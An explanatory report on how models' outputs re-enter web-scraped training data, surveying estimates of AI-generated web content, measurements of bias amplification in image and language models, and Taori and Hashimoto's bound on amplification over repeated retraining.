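# Bias amplification and model collapse: two ways retraining on web-scraped data can go wrong

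## How model output gets back into training data

Most of the text and images that machine-learning models train on come from the public web. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, models have produced a growing share of that material, so a developer who scrapes the web to train a new model also collects the output of older ones. This process, in which a model's outputs enter a later model's training data, is called a data feedback loop.

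*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives photo tagging as an example. A company trains a tagger on public photos and the tags people gave them. Some users then let the tagger label their new photos, others keep tagging by hand, and both kinds of photo end up online. When the company scrapes the web again to update the tagger, it collects the old tagger's labels along with the human ones. If the old tagger regularly labelled women doctors as nurses, those errors become training examples for the new one. Google's researchers similarly feared that their translation system would train on its own online translations, and they began to watermark its output by hiding a signal in the text that software can later recognise.

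Researchers fear two outcomes from such loops. In bias amplification, a skew in the data or the model, such as too many women labelled as nurses, grows with each retraining. In model collapse, models' output becomes less varied and accurate over repeated retraining until it no longer resembles the human-made data they were first trained on.

### Training sets, models and generations

Statisticians treat a training set as a sample from a distribution, which is everything that could turn up and how often it does. Nobody can write down the distribution of English sentences, but a scrape of the web draws billions of examples from it, much as a poll draws a thousand voters from an electorate. The shares in the sample differ from the true ones by chance, and this difference is the sampling error. The sample also contains few examples of the rare cases, which make up the distribution's tail.

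A generative model estimates the distribution from the sample. A language model does this one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write, it draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, says such models have "mapped the statistical distribution of human language", though chiefly for languages that are common in the training data.

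Synthetic data is data produced by a model, as opposed to human data, the text, images and labels that people make. A model generates a synthetic sentence by sampling from its estimate of the distribution, so errors in the estimate can show up in the sentence. The photo tagger is a narrower case because people still take the photos and only the tags are synthetic.

One round of the loop, called a generation, consists of training a model, publishing its outputs, and building the next training set. Much of the disagreement described later in this report depends on how researchers assume that set is built. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) distinguishes two scenarios from earlier research. Under replacement, the trainer discards the earlier data and uses only the previous model's output, while under accumulation, the trainer keeps the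 earlier data and adds to it. Either procedure can also include fresh human data at each round. Taori and Hashimoto's tagger uses accumulation with fresh human data. Each round adds *m* new hand-tagged photos and *k* machine-tagged ones to everything already collected, so a set that began with *n*₀ photos holds *n*₀ + *t*(*m* + *k*) after *t* rounds.

The choice of procedure greatly affects how much human data is left. Suppose the first training set has 1,000 human examples, and each round brings 1,000 synthetic examples and, if the procedure allows it, 1,000 new human ones.

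| Procedure | Next training set | Human share after nine rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1,000 outputs of the latest model | 0% |
| Replacement with fresh human data | 1,000 outputs and 1,000 new human examples | 50% |
| Accumulation | Everything so far, plus 1,000 outputs | 10% |
| Accumulation with fresh human data | Everything so far, plus 1,000 outputs and 1,000 new human examples | 53% |

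Under plain accumulation, the human share keeps falling, but the original thousand examples stay in the set, which matters a good deal for collapse. The real web is closest to the last row. Old pages often stay up and people keep writing new ones, though pages also disappear and nobody holds the proportions steady.

A real web scrape also collects the output of many companies' models at once, while most of the theory covers a single model trained on its own output. Whether the theory's results carry over to a mix of models is a separate question.

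### Fixed data and data that moves

A model can be skewed even if its output never returns to its training data. Suppose people tagged an archive of photos, labelling two-thirds of the women in healthcare as nurses and one-third as doctors. A tagger trained on this archive will probably favour "nurse" for these women too. If the developer retrains on the same archive every year, the skew will stay about the same size, with some variation from randomness in training. In this static problem, the data is fixed, and the size of the skew depends on the archive's contents and how the training method treats them.

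In the dynamic problem the archive changes, and it changes because of the model. Last year's tagger has labelled some of this year's photos. If it used "nurse" for more than two-thirds of the women, this year's archive is more skewed than last year's, and the next tagger learns from that one. If it used "nurse" for exactly two-thirds, the archive keeps its proportions however many rounds go by. So a loop does not have to make anything worse, but it gives an error somewhere to build up, and a fixed archive does not. (An archive can also drift for reasons that have nothing to do with models, for instance because more women become doctors. That is not feedback.)

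How much a model can change the archive depends partly on how much of the new material is synthetic. Researchers now have estimates of that share for the web.

### How much of the web is synthetic

By the most careful estimate so far, about 24% of web pages crawled in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls by Common Crawl between January 2019 and August 2026. Common Crawl is a nonprofit archive that copies a large part of the public web roughly once a month and supplies much of the raw text for language models.

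Web pages don't show whether a person or a model wrote them, so researchers rely on detectors, programs that judge from patterns in the wording whether a model was involved. Detectors sometimes flag human text and miss machine text. Visokay and colleagues measured the false alarms on 30 crawls from before 2022, when machine text was so rare that nearly every flag had to be a mistake. Their main detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages in those crawls and 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language. They measured the misses on collections of text of known origin. In one collection, Open Pangram caught 72% of the fully machine-written English texts. It caught only 36% of non-English machine text. They then used a statistical model to combine these error rates with the raw flags and weight the sample to match the whole crawl.

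The resulting interval is narrow, 22.9% to 24.4%, but it is only as good as its assumptions. The researchers calculated that the study's second detector did hardly better than chance on real web pages. The estimate therefore depends heavily on Open Pangram, and on the assumption that it misses AI-generated text about as often on the web as in the benchmark. The non-English figures are the least reliable because their test texts came from roughly 2023-era models and covered only some of the languages.

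The upward trend is more certain than the exact level. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It also varies widely by type of site and language. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank, a score that is high when many well-linked sites link to a site. On the highest-scoring sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text in August 2026. On the lowest-scoring sites, which are mostly those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals, 27.5% did. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages, 17.0% for pages with no English, and about 6% on .gov and .edu sites.

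The Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, found a much lower number. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, drew 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and ran them through the same Open Pangram detector. It flagged 10% of pages in July 2026, and over a third of pages published after ChatGPT's release. The second figure is based on limited data. According to Pew's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random subset of the web.

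Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked only at new material. They took monthly samples from the Internet Archive between August 2022 and May 2025, using the oldest saved copy of each page. They kept the English pages and ran the longest paragraph of each through a commercial detector from the same developer, Pangram. By mid-2025 the detector classed roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

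Much of the difference between these numbers comes from what each study counted. Dolezal and colleagues measured the AI share of new pages, as Pew roughly did with its dated pages, and both got about 35%. The 24% and 10% figures are shares of all pages, including everything people wrote before 2022 that is still online. The AI share of all pages can keep rising even after the share of new pages levels off. The firm Graphite, whose figures Visokay and colleagues cite, found a roughly stable AI share among new English-language articles from early 2025 to early 2026, a period in which the share of all pages was climbing fast.

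Pew's estimate is 10% and Visokay and colleagues' is 32.8%, although both cover nearly the same thing, English pages in Common Crawl in the summer of 2026. Visokay and colleagues corrected for detector error and Pew did not, but that cannot explain the whole gap. If Open Pangram has a false alarm rate of 1%, as it did in Pew's early samples, and catches 72% of machine text, then Pew's 10% becomes (10 − 1) / (72 − 1), or about 13%. The two teams also set the detector's threshold differently, and a stricter setting misses more AI text. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, and they found that long pages contain AI text about twice as often as short ones. These choices probably explain a good part of the remaining gap, though neither team tested that. For the share of all pages, 24% is the better-founded estimate, but it is more uncertain than its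 stated interval suggests.

The three studies leave out most pages behind logins and most short social media posts. They count pages or sites, whereas developers count tokens. They also treat a page that a person wrote and a chatbot polished the same as one that a chatbot wrote from scratch.

### What the synthetic pages are like

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the content of web pages changes as the AI share rises, by checking whether monthly measures of that content moved with the AI share. Two of these measures did. Pages became more similar in meaning (a correlation of 0.47, where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one), and more of them had a positive tone (0.56). In a direct comparison, AI pages were 33% more similar to one another than human pages were, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment.

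They found no significant change in the variety of writing styles or in factual accuracy, which they tested by having 50 people check claims from the pages. These null results are weak evidence that nothing changed. A test with 33 monthly samples can easily miss a modest effect, and style was measured crudely, by counting the three-character sequences two pages share. The positive results need some caution too, since anything else that shifted steadily between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with the AI share.

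These findings describe the web, which supplies training data, but Dolezal and colleagues did not train a model on the pages. The sameness and cheerfulness they measured come from how current models write and what people ask them to write. They argue that a 35% share turns model collapse from a theoretical risk into "an empirical concern", and future scrapes will probably contain more uniform text. Only a training experiment can show whether a model that learns from such a scrape becomes more uniform itself.

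### From crawled page to training example

A page in Common Crawl may still be filtered out before training. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at over 300 billion pages, many of them duplicates, leftover code or material developers do not want, so most developers start from a filtered version. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) reports that DCLM-Baseline, a public training set, keeps only about 3 trillion of 240 trillion tokens.

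Ordinary filters look for quality, and machine text can pass them. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), researchers followed the output of tools such as Nepenthes, which traps web crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages generated by a simple word-chaining program. When they rebuilt the filtering steps of FineWeb, a public training set of 15 trillion tokens, 3.0% of the archived maze pages survived. They then searched the released FineWeb and found one such page, which the language filter had scored as English with a confidence of 0.985. That survival rate is low, but these pipelines also discard a great deal of human writing. Fluent text from a modern chatbot should pass more often than this nonsense.

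Developers train on recent web text, not just old archives, so their data can include model output. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that the stated training cutoffs of Anthropic's current models and xAI's Grok 4.7 fall in June 2026. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a study that used web pages from before 2023, notes that those pages probably contain little AI text and that the share of AI text in Common Crawl will rise.

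Some developers now filter out AI-generated content specifically. Microsoft (2026) pre-trained its model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated data and chose to use no synthetic data at that stage (pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from bulk text). According to a published summary of the company's report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft also detects and removes AI-generated content within the sources it collects. However, Microsoft's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* lists synthetic data in the later training stages and in the quality classification that helps the company curate its pre-training data. For images, *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates and using an in-house detector to take out AI-generated pictures, which together cut the collection from about 5 billion images to 3 billion.

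Other researchers add synthetic text on purpose. *Recycling the Web* (2025) generated general-purpose text at large scale, mixed it one to one with web text, and improved the resulting models overall. The researchers knew which half was synthetic and chose how to make it. In the feedback loop, a developer who scrapes a chatbot-written page usually doesn't know that it is synthetic or how it was made. For most commercial models, outsiders cannot tell which of these policies applies, because developers tend to keep the detailed composition of their training data private.

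## Biased data and biased models in a single training run

A model trained once on fixed data can reproduce a skew in that data, enlarge it, shrink it or reverse it. To tell which has happened, researchers measure one chosen skew with a number called a bias statistic, such as the share of healthcare workers that a tagger labels "nurse".

### What to compare the number with

A bias statistic means little without a reference figure to compare it with. This reference can be the corresponding share in the training data, the original human data or the real workforce, or a stated ideal such as an even split.

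The choice of reference can determine whether a model appears to amplify bias. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) tested FitBERT, a tool that fills in missing words using the language model BERT, on sentences about occupations. They scored its choice of pronouns on a scale where a positive number means more skew than the reference. The same outputs scored 0.137 against an even split of "he" and "she", 0.037 against counts from Wikipedia (part of BERT's training data), and −0.125 against US labour statistics for 2016.

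In the strict sense, a model amplifies bias when its output is more skewed than its own training data. Suppose women are 40% of a country's doctors but only 20% of the doctors in an image archive. The archive is biased before any model is trained on it. If 20% of the doctors drawn by a model trained on the archive are women, the model shows bias inheritance, because it reproduces the data's skew without increasing it. If only 10% are women, it shows one-round amplification.

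Many studies compare a model's output with labour statistics instead of its training data, often because the training data is secret. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that the image generator Gen-4 exaggerated gender bias by about 44% relative to US labour data, while Nova Canvas and Titan G1 V2 reduced it. Such a figure combines the gap between the workforce and the training data with the gap between the training data and the model's output, so a developer can't use it to determine which of the two to fix.

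A model that matches its data exactly can still be unfair. Wang and Russakovsky examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and found almost no bias amplification at nearly every risk threshold. Yet at all realistic thresholds, the tool wrongly classed people as high risk much more often in one of the two racial groups they compared than in the other. The arrest records behind such tools are themselves biased, and a tool that matches them reproduces those biases.

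### Nurses, doctors and the likeliest label

Taori and Hashimoto use a simple example to show how a model can amplify a skew. A training set contains visually indistinguishable pictures of healthcare workers, two-thirds labeled "nurse" and one-third labeled "doctor". A tagger that always picks the most likely label calls them all nurses, so the share of nurses rises from two-thirds to 100%, an amplification of one-third. If the tagger instead samples labels at random, choosing "nurse" two-thirds of the time, the share stays at two-thirds.

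The tagger that amplifies the skew is also more accurate. It labels every nurse correctly and every doctor incorrectly, so its accuracy is 2/3, or 67%. The sampling tagger is right only when its random draw matches the true label, so its accuracy is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, or 56%. More generally, if a share *p* of the indistinguishable pictures carries the majority label, always choosing that label amplifies the skew by 1 − *p* and raises accuracy by (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) compared with sampling. A developer who selects models for accuracy alone will therefore choose the one that amplifies the skew.

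This conflict arises only when some of the pictures are ambiguous. A tagger that could tell every nurse from every doctor would reproduce the two-thirds exactly. Wang and Russakovsky make the general point that a perfectly accurate classifier does not amplify bias.

Language models make a similar choice at every token, and a setting called temperature controls it. At 0 the model always takes the most likely token, at 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and above 1 it makes the probabilities more even. *B-score* (2025) describes a test in which researchers repeatedly asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random digit. At temperature 0 it always gave its most likely answer, 7. At 1.5, the highest setting they tried, it still gave 7 about 40% of the time, compared with an ideal of 10%. Sampling stops the decoding rule from increasing a skew, but it can't remove a skew already in the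 model's probabilities.

### Measuring amplification in image labels

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) made the first measurement of this kind and introduced the term "bias amplification" in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained a model on imSitu, a collection of web images, each labeled with a verb for the activity shown and with the people or things taking part. They kept only activities that involve people, which left about 60,000 images and 212 verbs. For each verb, they compared men's share of the people doing the activity in the training labels with men's share in the model's predictions for new images. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training set and 16% in the predictions.

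Their summary figure, mean amplification, is the average change in the share of whichever gender was already in the majority. It was 0.050, or five percentage points, for the verbs, and 0.036 in a second test on 66 kinds of object in the image set MS-COCO. Only 46% of the verbs showed any amplification. Amplification averaged 7.2 points for verbs with a training skew above 70%, and 8.1 points for objects above that threshold.

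The nurse example suggests the reverse, since a stronger skew leaves less room to grow. But real pictures usually contain some evidence of a person's gender. A weak skew in the training labels will rarely override that evidence, and a strong one probably does so more often.

Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the model's predictions to keep the gender ratio for each verb or object close to the training ratio. This cut amplification on the test images by 40.5% for verbs and 47.5% for objects. Accuracy barely fell, from 24.14% to 24.01% for verbs and from 45.40% to 45.38% for objects. The trade-off between accuracy and amplification is much steeper in the nurse example because every picture there is equally ambiguous, whereas an adjustment like this one can change labels mostly on borderline pictures. The adjustment only aims to match the training ratio, and the survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation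 in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that removing amplification leaves the data's own bias in place.

Wang and Russakovsky reanalysed the MS-COCO predictions and found that the original metric could mislead. Men are 56% of the people pictured with ovens, so ovens counted as a male object under the metric. But the dataset has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men appear with ovens less often than expected by chance. When the model strengthened the link between women and ovens, measured bias fell.

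The original metric also couldn't show where an error came from. Men were 70% of the people with keyboards in the data and 83% in the predictions. The model could have been reporting too many keyboards in pictures of men, or too many men in pictures with keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky checked both possibilities against the true labels and found that the model reported keyboards too rarely in pictures of men, but reported men too often in pictures with keyboards, at 78% instead of 70%. The error therefore came mainly from how the model predicted gender, so retraining the object detector would have targeted the wrong part of the model.

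Their own metric keeps the two directions apart. For a group *a*, such as women, and a label *t*, such as "oven", it takes one of two differences:

- from group to label: Δ = P(model predicts *t*, given *a*) − P(*t*, given *a*)
- from label to group: Δ = P(model predicts *a*, given *t*) − P(*a*, given *t*)

A pair contributes Δ to the score if *a* and *t* occur together in the training data more often than by chance, and −Δ otherwise, so weakening an already weak link also counts as amplification. The metric is the average over all pairs. *DPA* (2024) proposes a metric that defines direction the same way, but estimates the link between group and label by training a separate model to predict one from the other.

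Even a well-built metric can measure a trivial effect. In the MS-COCO test, nearly all of the average amplification came from a badly placed decision threshold, the score above which the model answers "man". The model predicted "man" for 75.6% of images when the true figure was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the threshold until the two shares matched, amplification on the original metric fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' more elaborate correction had reduced it to 0.021.

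Chance also affects amplification scores. Wang and Russakovsky trained three types of image model five times each on a set of celebrity faces. The scores varied too much between runs to rank the three types by amplification, although the ranking by accuracy was stable. A score from a single run may therefore be partly luck, and 25 of the 48 fairness papers they surveyed had no error bars.

### Image generators and mismatched captions

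Comparing a model's output with its training data is harder for image generators, because researchers have to decide which training examples correspond to a prompt. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a public collection of captioned web images. They covered 62 occupations and generated 500 images for each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". On average, the generated images were 12.57 percentage points further from an even gender split than the training images whose captions mention the occupation.

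Much of this gap came from the captions. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. The prompts never mention gender, so the fair comparison is with training images whose captions don't mention it either. Women were 25% of the engineers in all the training images, but 10% of those in images with no gender word in the caption and 10% of those the model generated.

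| Training images used for comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |

When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points, partly because many captions state the person's gender and the model's images match it. For captions that don't state gender, amplification was 2.05 points. Both figures are statistically distinguishable from zero, so the model does amplify bias a little, but most of the original 12.57 points reflected a difference between the captions and the earlier prompts.

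This result suggests that the training process accounts for little of the skew, but the pictures are just as skewed. People often give image generators short prompts, and 10% of the engineers in the resulting pictures are women. If they post those pictures online, the next scrape will contain a higher proportion of male engineers than the last one.

### Language models

Few developers publish their training text, so most measurements of one-round amplification in language models use OLMo, a model family that the Allen Institute for AI released with its data. In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues compared the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo with its training text, Dolma. They counted gendered words near 220 occupations in Dolma, then collected over 3 million responses to prompts about the same occupations. Dolma already leans male, with only 28 of the occupations linked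 more often to women.

The base model, which had only been pre-trained, was more skewed than the data. Thaler and colleagues measured an average distance from an even split of 0.25 in Dolma and 0.35 in the model's text. This means the more common gender accounted for about 75% of the gendered mentions of a typical occupation in the data and about 85% in the output. Some of that difference may come from the kind of mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues found in captions, because the prompts were short templates and Dolma's sentences are not.

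Commercial chatbots go through further training after this stage. Thaler and colleagues also tested a version of OLMo after two more stages, fine-tuning on example answers and then training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It scored 0.25, the same as Dolma, but it over-represented women in most occupations. Comparing the scores without the direction of the bias would wrongly suggest that the model had inherited Dolma's bias unchanged.

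The additional training data doesn't obviously explain the reversal. The example answers still contained more male words than female ones (61% to 39%), and the preferred answers also leaned male, though less strongly than the rejected ones. Preference training pushes a model away from the rejected answers as well as towards the preferred ones, so it can carry the model past the proportions in either set. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this happened here.

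*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) followed the newer OLMo 3 through each stage of training. The researchers asked the model for short narratives about workers in 15 occupations without stating a gender, and recorded which gender it chose. The odds that it chose a woman were 2.31 times the base model's odds after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training, and 3.14 times after a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If the base model had chosen women half the time, the final model would choose them 76% of the time. Stereotypes about particular jobs persisted, and carpenters and mechanics remained overwhelmingly male.

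In the example answers used for fine-tuning, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that this data doesn't explain the direction or size of the change. The base model can't follow instructions, so it received a differently worded prompt, which may explain part of the first jump. The later steps used identical prompts, but their results have overlapping margins of error. The overall shift towards women is well supported, but the evidence for a steady increase from stage to stage is weaker.

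A skew can also enter after training, when software turns the model's probabilities into text. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) isolates this step in diffusion language models, which fill in a row of blanks over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The default software for one such model, LLaDA, draws a word for every blank and keeps the words with the highest probability. If it draws "she" where "he" was more likely, it will probably discard the word and draw again later.

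For stories about a manager, LLaDA's own probabilities favoured a woman 66% of the time, but only 21% of the finished stories had one. A preference for the majority cannot explain this drop alone, because women were the majority. Che and colleagues found a second effect, in which filling in the highest-confidence words first tends to produce a male-leaning context before any pronoun appears. Because the stories are compared with the model's own probabilities, the whole gap comes from the decoding software.

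Qwen2.5, an ordinary left-to-right model, served as a comparison. Always choosing the most likely token raised the overall share of women in its stories only from 78.6% to 81.7%. This average probably understates the effect. Without randomness, a model writes the same story every time it gets the same prompt, so each prompt yields either all women or none, and these changes in opposite directions partly cancel in the average.

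### Training on text that a model wrote

All these models learned mainly from human data. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of training partly on synthetic text. They use "bias inheritance" more broadly than it is defined above, to mean any bias that passes from synthetic data into a model, whether or not it grows.

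The researchers had Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write professional biographies and answers to opinion surveys. The prompts introduced six types of gender or cultural bias. Some named a group openly, some hinted at it through a person's name, and others asked for direct comparisons between groups. They mixed this text with real data at 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the total, and fine-tuned the same model on each mix. The sets were small, with 3,600 examples for gender and 2,833 for culture. They tested the resulting models on ten tasks.

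In one task, the model had to name a person's profession from their biography. Adding synthetic text made it more accurate for men and less accurate for women, whatever the type or amount of bias. Recommended salaries rose for both, but rose more for men under nearly every type of bias. On cultural tasks closely tied to bias, such as detecting misogyny, performance dropped even with small amounts of synthetic text.

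In several cases the bias didn't simply carry over:

- Tasks less directly tied to bias, such as detecting hate speech, improved when synthetic text made up 10% or 20% of the mix.
- In generated stories, negative adjectives became rarer for Spanish characters, but more common for Arabic ones once the synthetic share reached 20%.
- When the prompts said nothing about gender, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions. Training on them still widened the accuracy gap in men's favour.
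- With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and a much larger set of 89,600 biographies, half of them synthetic, recommended salaries rose for women and fell for men.

Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini's earlier training to be fair and inclusive explains the last result. That would fit the drift towards women in OLMo's later stages, but the test also used far more data and a different set of professions, so the cause is uncertain. The Llama biographies are the hardest result to explain as simple inheritance, because a developer who counted the women in the training text would have expected the opposite. Most of the synthetic text was also biased by design, so the sizes of these effects are a poor guide to what would happen with an ordinary web scrape.

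### One step is not a trend

These measurements all compare the skew in the training data with the skew in the model's output after a single round of training. Li and colleagues also repeated their gender experiment for several rounds, with half of each training set synthetic, and the salary gap kept widening. With a different share of synthetic data or a different decoding rule, the gap might have settled or faded. The size of the change in the first round is not enough to predict whether a gap will widen, settle or fade.

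## Bias amplification when outputs become training data

How much a skew grows over repeated retraining depends on how much each model adds to the skew in its training data and how much new human data dilutes the result. Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on the total growth in terms of these two quantities, then repeatedly retrained image and text models to test whether the growth stayed within that limit.

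### The loop, step by step

Their loop works like the photo tagger's. It starts with *n*₀ human-labelled examples. Each round adds *m* more labelled by people and *k* labelled by the latest model, and the developer then trains a new model on all the examples collected so far.

Taori and Hashimoto measure amplification as the gap in the bias statistic between the latest model's output and the original human data. They don't compare a model with its own training set, because after the first round that set contains earlier models' labels and may have drifted too.

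The likeliest-label tagger in the nurse example labels every new picture "nurse", although people label only two-thirds that way. If people and the tagger each label half of the new pictures, 5/6 of each new batch is labelled "nurse", the average of 2/3 and 1. The initial pictures become a smaller share of the training set as batches are added, so the proportion labelled "nurse" in the whole set approaches 5/6, or 83%. If the set starts with 1,000 pictures and each round adds 1,000 labelled by people and 1,000 labelled by the tagger, the proportion reaches 78% after one round and 82% after nine. If the tagger labels four out of every five new pictures, the proportion approaches 14/15, or 93%.

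The tagger's output is 100% nurses in every round. Someone who tested only the tagger would see no change, even as the doctors' share of the archive fell from a third towards a sixth, or even a fifteenth.

### Faithful training procedures

A tagger that samples its labels avoids this drift because its output has the same skew as its training data, whatever that skew is. Taori and Hashimoto call a training procedure with this property "uniformly faithful" (in their 2022 preprint, "consistently calibrated"). To define it, they give each input *x* with label *y* a bias score φ(*x*, *y*), for instance 1 if the label is "nurse" and 0 if not. A procedure is faithful with error δ if, averaged over training runs,

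|mean φ in the training data − mean φ in the model's output| ≤ δ

for every possible way of labelling the same inputs.

The words "every possible way" matter because the loop keeps changing the labels. The likeliest-label tagger makes no error on an archive that is all nurses. It adds 33 points to the nurses' share when that share is 67%, and almost 50 when it is just over half. So its δ is one half, even though a test on the original archive would measure an error of a third.

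One way to get a small δ is to learn the label probabilities accurately and sample from them. If the learned probabilities are within δ of the true ones, the sampled labels are faithful to within δ for any bias score between 0 and 1. Always choosing the most probable label does not guarantee this.

Some models that always choose the top label still behave like samplers. Taori and Hashimoto rely here on a conjecture by Nakkiran and Bansal, called distributional generalization, about networks trained until they fit every training example. Such a network has memorised one picture as a nurse and a near-identical one as a doctor. A new picture will probably get the label of the training pictures it most resembles, so about a third of the new pictures come out as doctors. The conjecture covers only groups that the network can tell apart. For example, the network might reproduce the nurses' share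 among hospital photos if it can reliably recognise a hospital photo.

### A limit on the growth

For a procedure with error δ, Taori and Hashimoto proved that after any number of rounds

amplification ≤ (*m* + *k*)/*m* × δ.

If people label half of the new examples, the total error can never exceed twice the one-round error. If they label a fifth, the limit is five times the one-round error.

The proof follows the gap *b* between the training set's bias statistic and that of the original human data. A model trained on this set has a gap of at most *b* + δ. The next training set mixes the old data with *k* examples from that model and *m* from people, whose gap is zero. If *n*ₜ is the size of the set after round *t*, then

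*b*ₜ ≤ (1 − *m*/*n*ₜ) *b*ₜ₋₁ + (*k*/*n*ₜ) δ.

Human examples shrink the gap in proportion to its size, while the model's examples widen it by a fixed amount. These effects balance when *mb* = *k*δ. The gap starts at zero, so it never rises above this balance point, *k*δ/*m*. The newest model can add another δ, which gives the limit above, (*k*/*m* + 1)δ. The step-by-step formula gives a tighter limit in early rounds, when the gap has had little time to grow.

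Without new human data, *m* is zero and the simple formula gives no limit. The step-by-step formula still gives one if the developer keeps the old data. Each round then widens the gap by at most *k*δ/*n*ₜ, which shrinks as the archive grows. With batches as large as the initial set, the tenth model can be off by at most 2.9δ and the hundredth by 5.2δ. If new data replaces the old data, each model can add a full δ, so the tenth can be off by up to 10δ.

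### A small error, compounded

The tagger that always picks the most likely label adds all its bias in the first round, but a smaller error can build up gradually. Suppose a tagger's output has the same odds of "nurse" (the number of nurses per doctor) as its training data, but raised to the power 1.1. This is an invented example, and its figures are calculated rather than measured. If two-thirds of the training labels are "nurse", the odds are 2. The tagger then produces odds of 2^1.1 = 2.14, or a 68.2% share, which is an increase of 1.5 percentage points in one round.

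If each new tagger trains only on the previous one's labels, the exponents multiply. The tenth tagger's odds are 2 to the power 1.1¹⁰, or about 6, so it calls 86% of the workers nurses. The twentieth calls 99% of them nurses. Adding fresh human labels changes this outcome substantially.

| Next training set | "Nurse" share in the output | Points above human data | Limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
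| Replacement | 86% for the tenth tagger, and rising | 19.1 | 21.3 |
| Accumulation, with batches as large as the initial set | 71.5% for the tenth tagger, and rising | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| One-fifth of new labels from people | Settles at 76.6% | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Half of new labels from people | Settles at 69.9% | 3.3 | 4.3 |

The last two rows settle at the same level whether or not the developer keeps the old data. Keeping it only slows the approach.

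The limits in the table use a δ of 2.13 points, the most this tagger ever adds, which happens when its training data is about 81% nurses. A researcher who tested only the first tagger would put δ at 1.5 points and predict a maximum of 3.0 points with half the labels from people and 7.6 with a fifth. The tagger exceeds both. Taori and Hashimoto estimate δ from the first model in their experiments, but they acknowledge that this gives only a lower bound on the true value and treat it as a practical guide.

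A loop can also spread an improvement. If the tagger raised the odds to the power 0.9 instead, ten rounds of replacement would lower the nurses' share from 67% to 56%. Taori and Hashimoto note that their argument also applies to training methods that reduce a skew.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that the inputs never change, so the tagger can affect which labels appear online but not which photos people take. That is plausible for photo tagging. But a chatbot or image generator creates the content itself, so the theorem doesn't cover a web that fills up with generated pictures.

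It also assumes that people keep labelling as they did at the start. Their labels move the archive back towards the original proportions only if the labels themselves still have those proportions. If people who see "nurse" on most photos of women in hospitals begin to tag their own photos the same way, this correction weakens. Human data can also change for unrelated reasons. Taori and Hashimoto mention the arrival of the iPhone, which changed the pictures people took and uploaded. Amplification would then have to be measured against a reference that changes over time.

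The theorem assumes a constant ratio of *k* to *m*, but the machine-made share of web content has been rising, and the limit rises with it. The theorem also assumes that every output is equally likely to end up online, although people tend to post the outputs they like.

The limit also assumes that the error δ does not increase as the training set grows, which is common in practice but not guaranteed. It applies to the average over many runs, so a single run can exceed it by chance.

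### Two experiments with images

Taori and Hashimoto first ran the loop on CIFAR-5m, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They rebalanced it so that half the pictures were dogs, which made dogs nine times as common as any other category. They started with 50,000 pictures, then added 5,000 and retrained an image classifier from scratch in each of 90 rounds. They measured bias as the share of pictures that the classifier labeled as dogs.

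The dog share rose by 0.8 points when the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 when it labelled half. Both results were well within the theorem's limit. Accuracy also improved, by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the training set had grown tenfold. The limit was loose because the theorem keeps δ at its initial value, while the real error probably shrank as the training set grew. When the researchers trained each model on a random 50,000 pictures from the growing set, amplification was larger and came closer to the limit.

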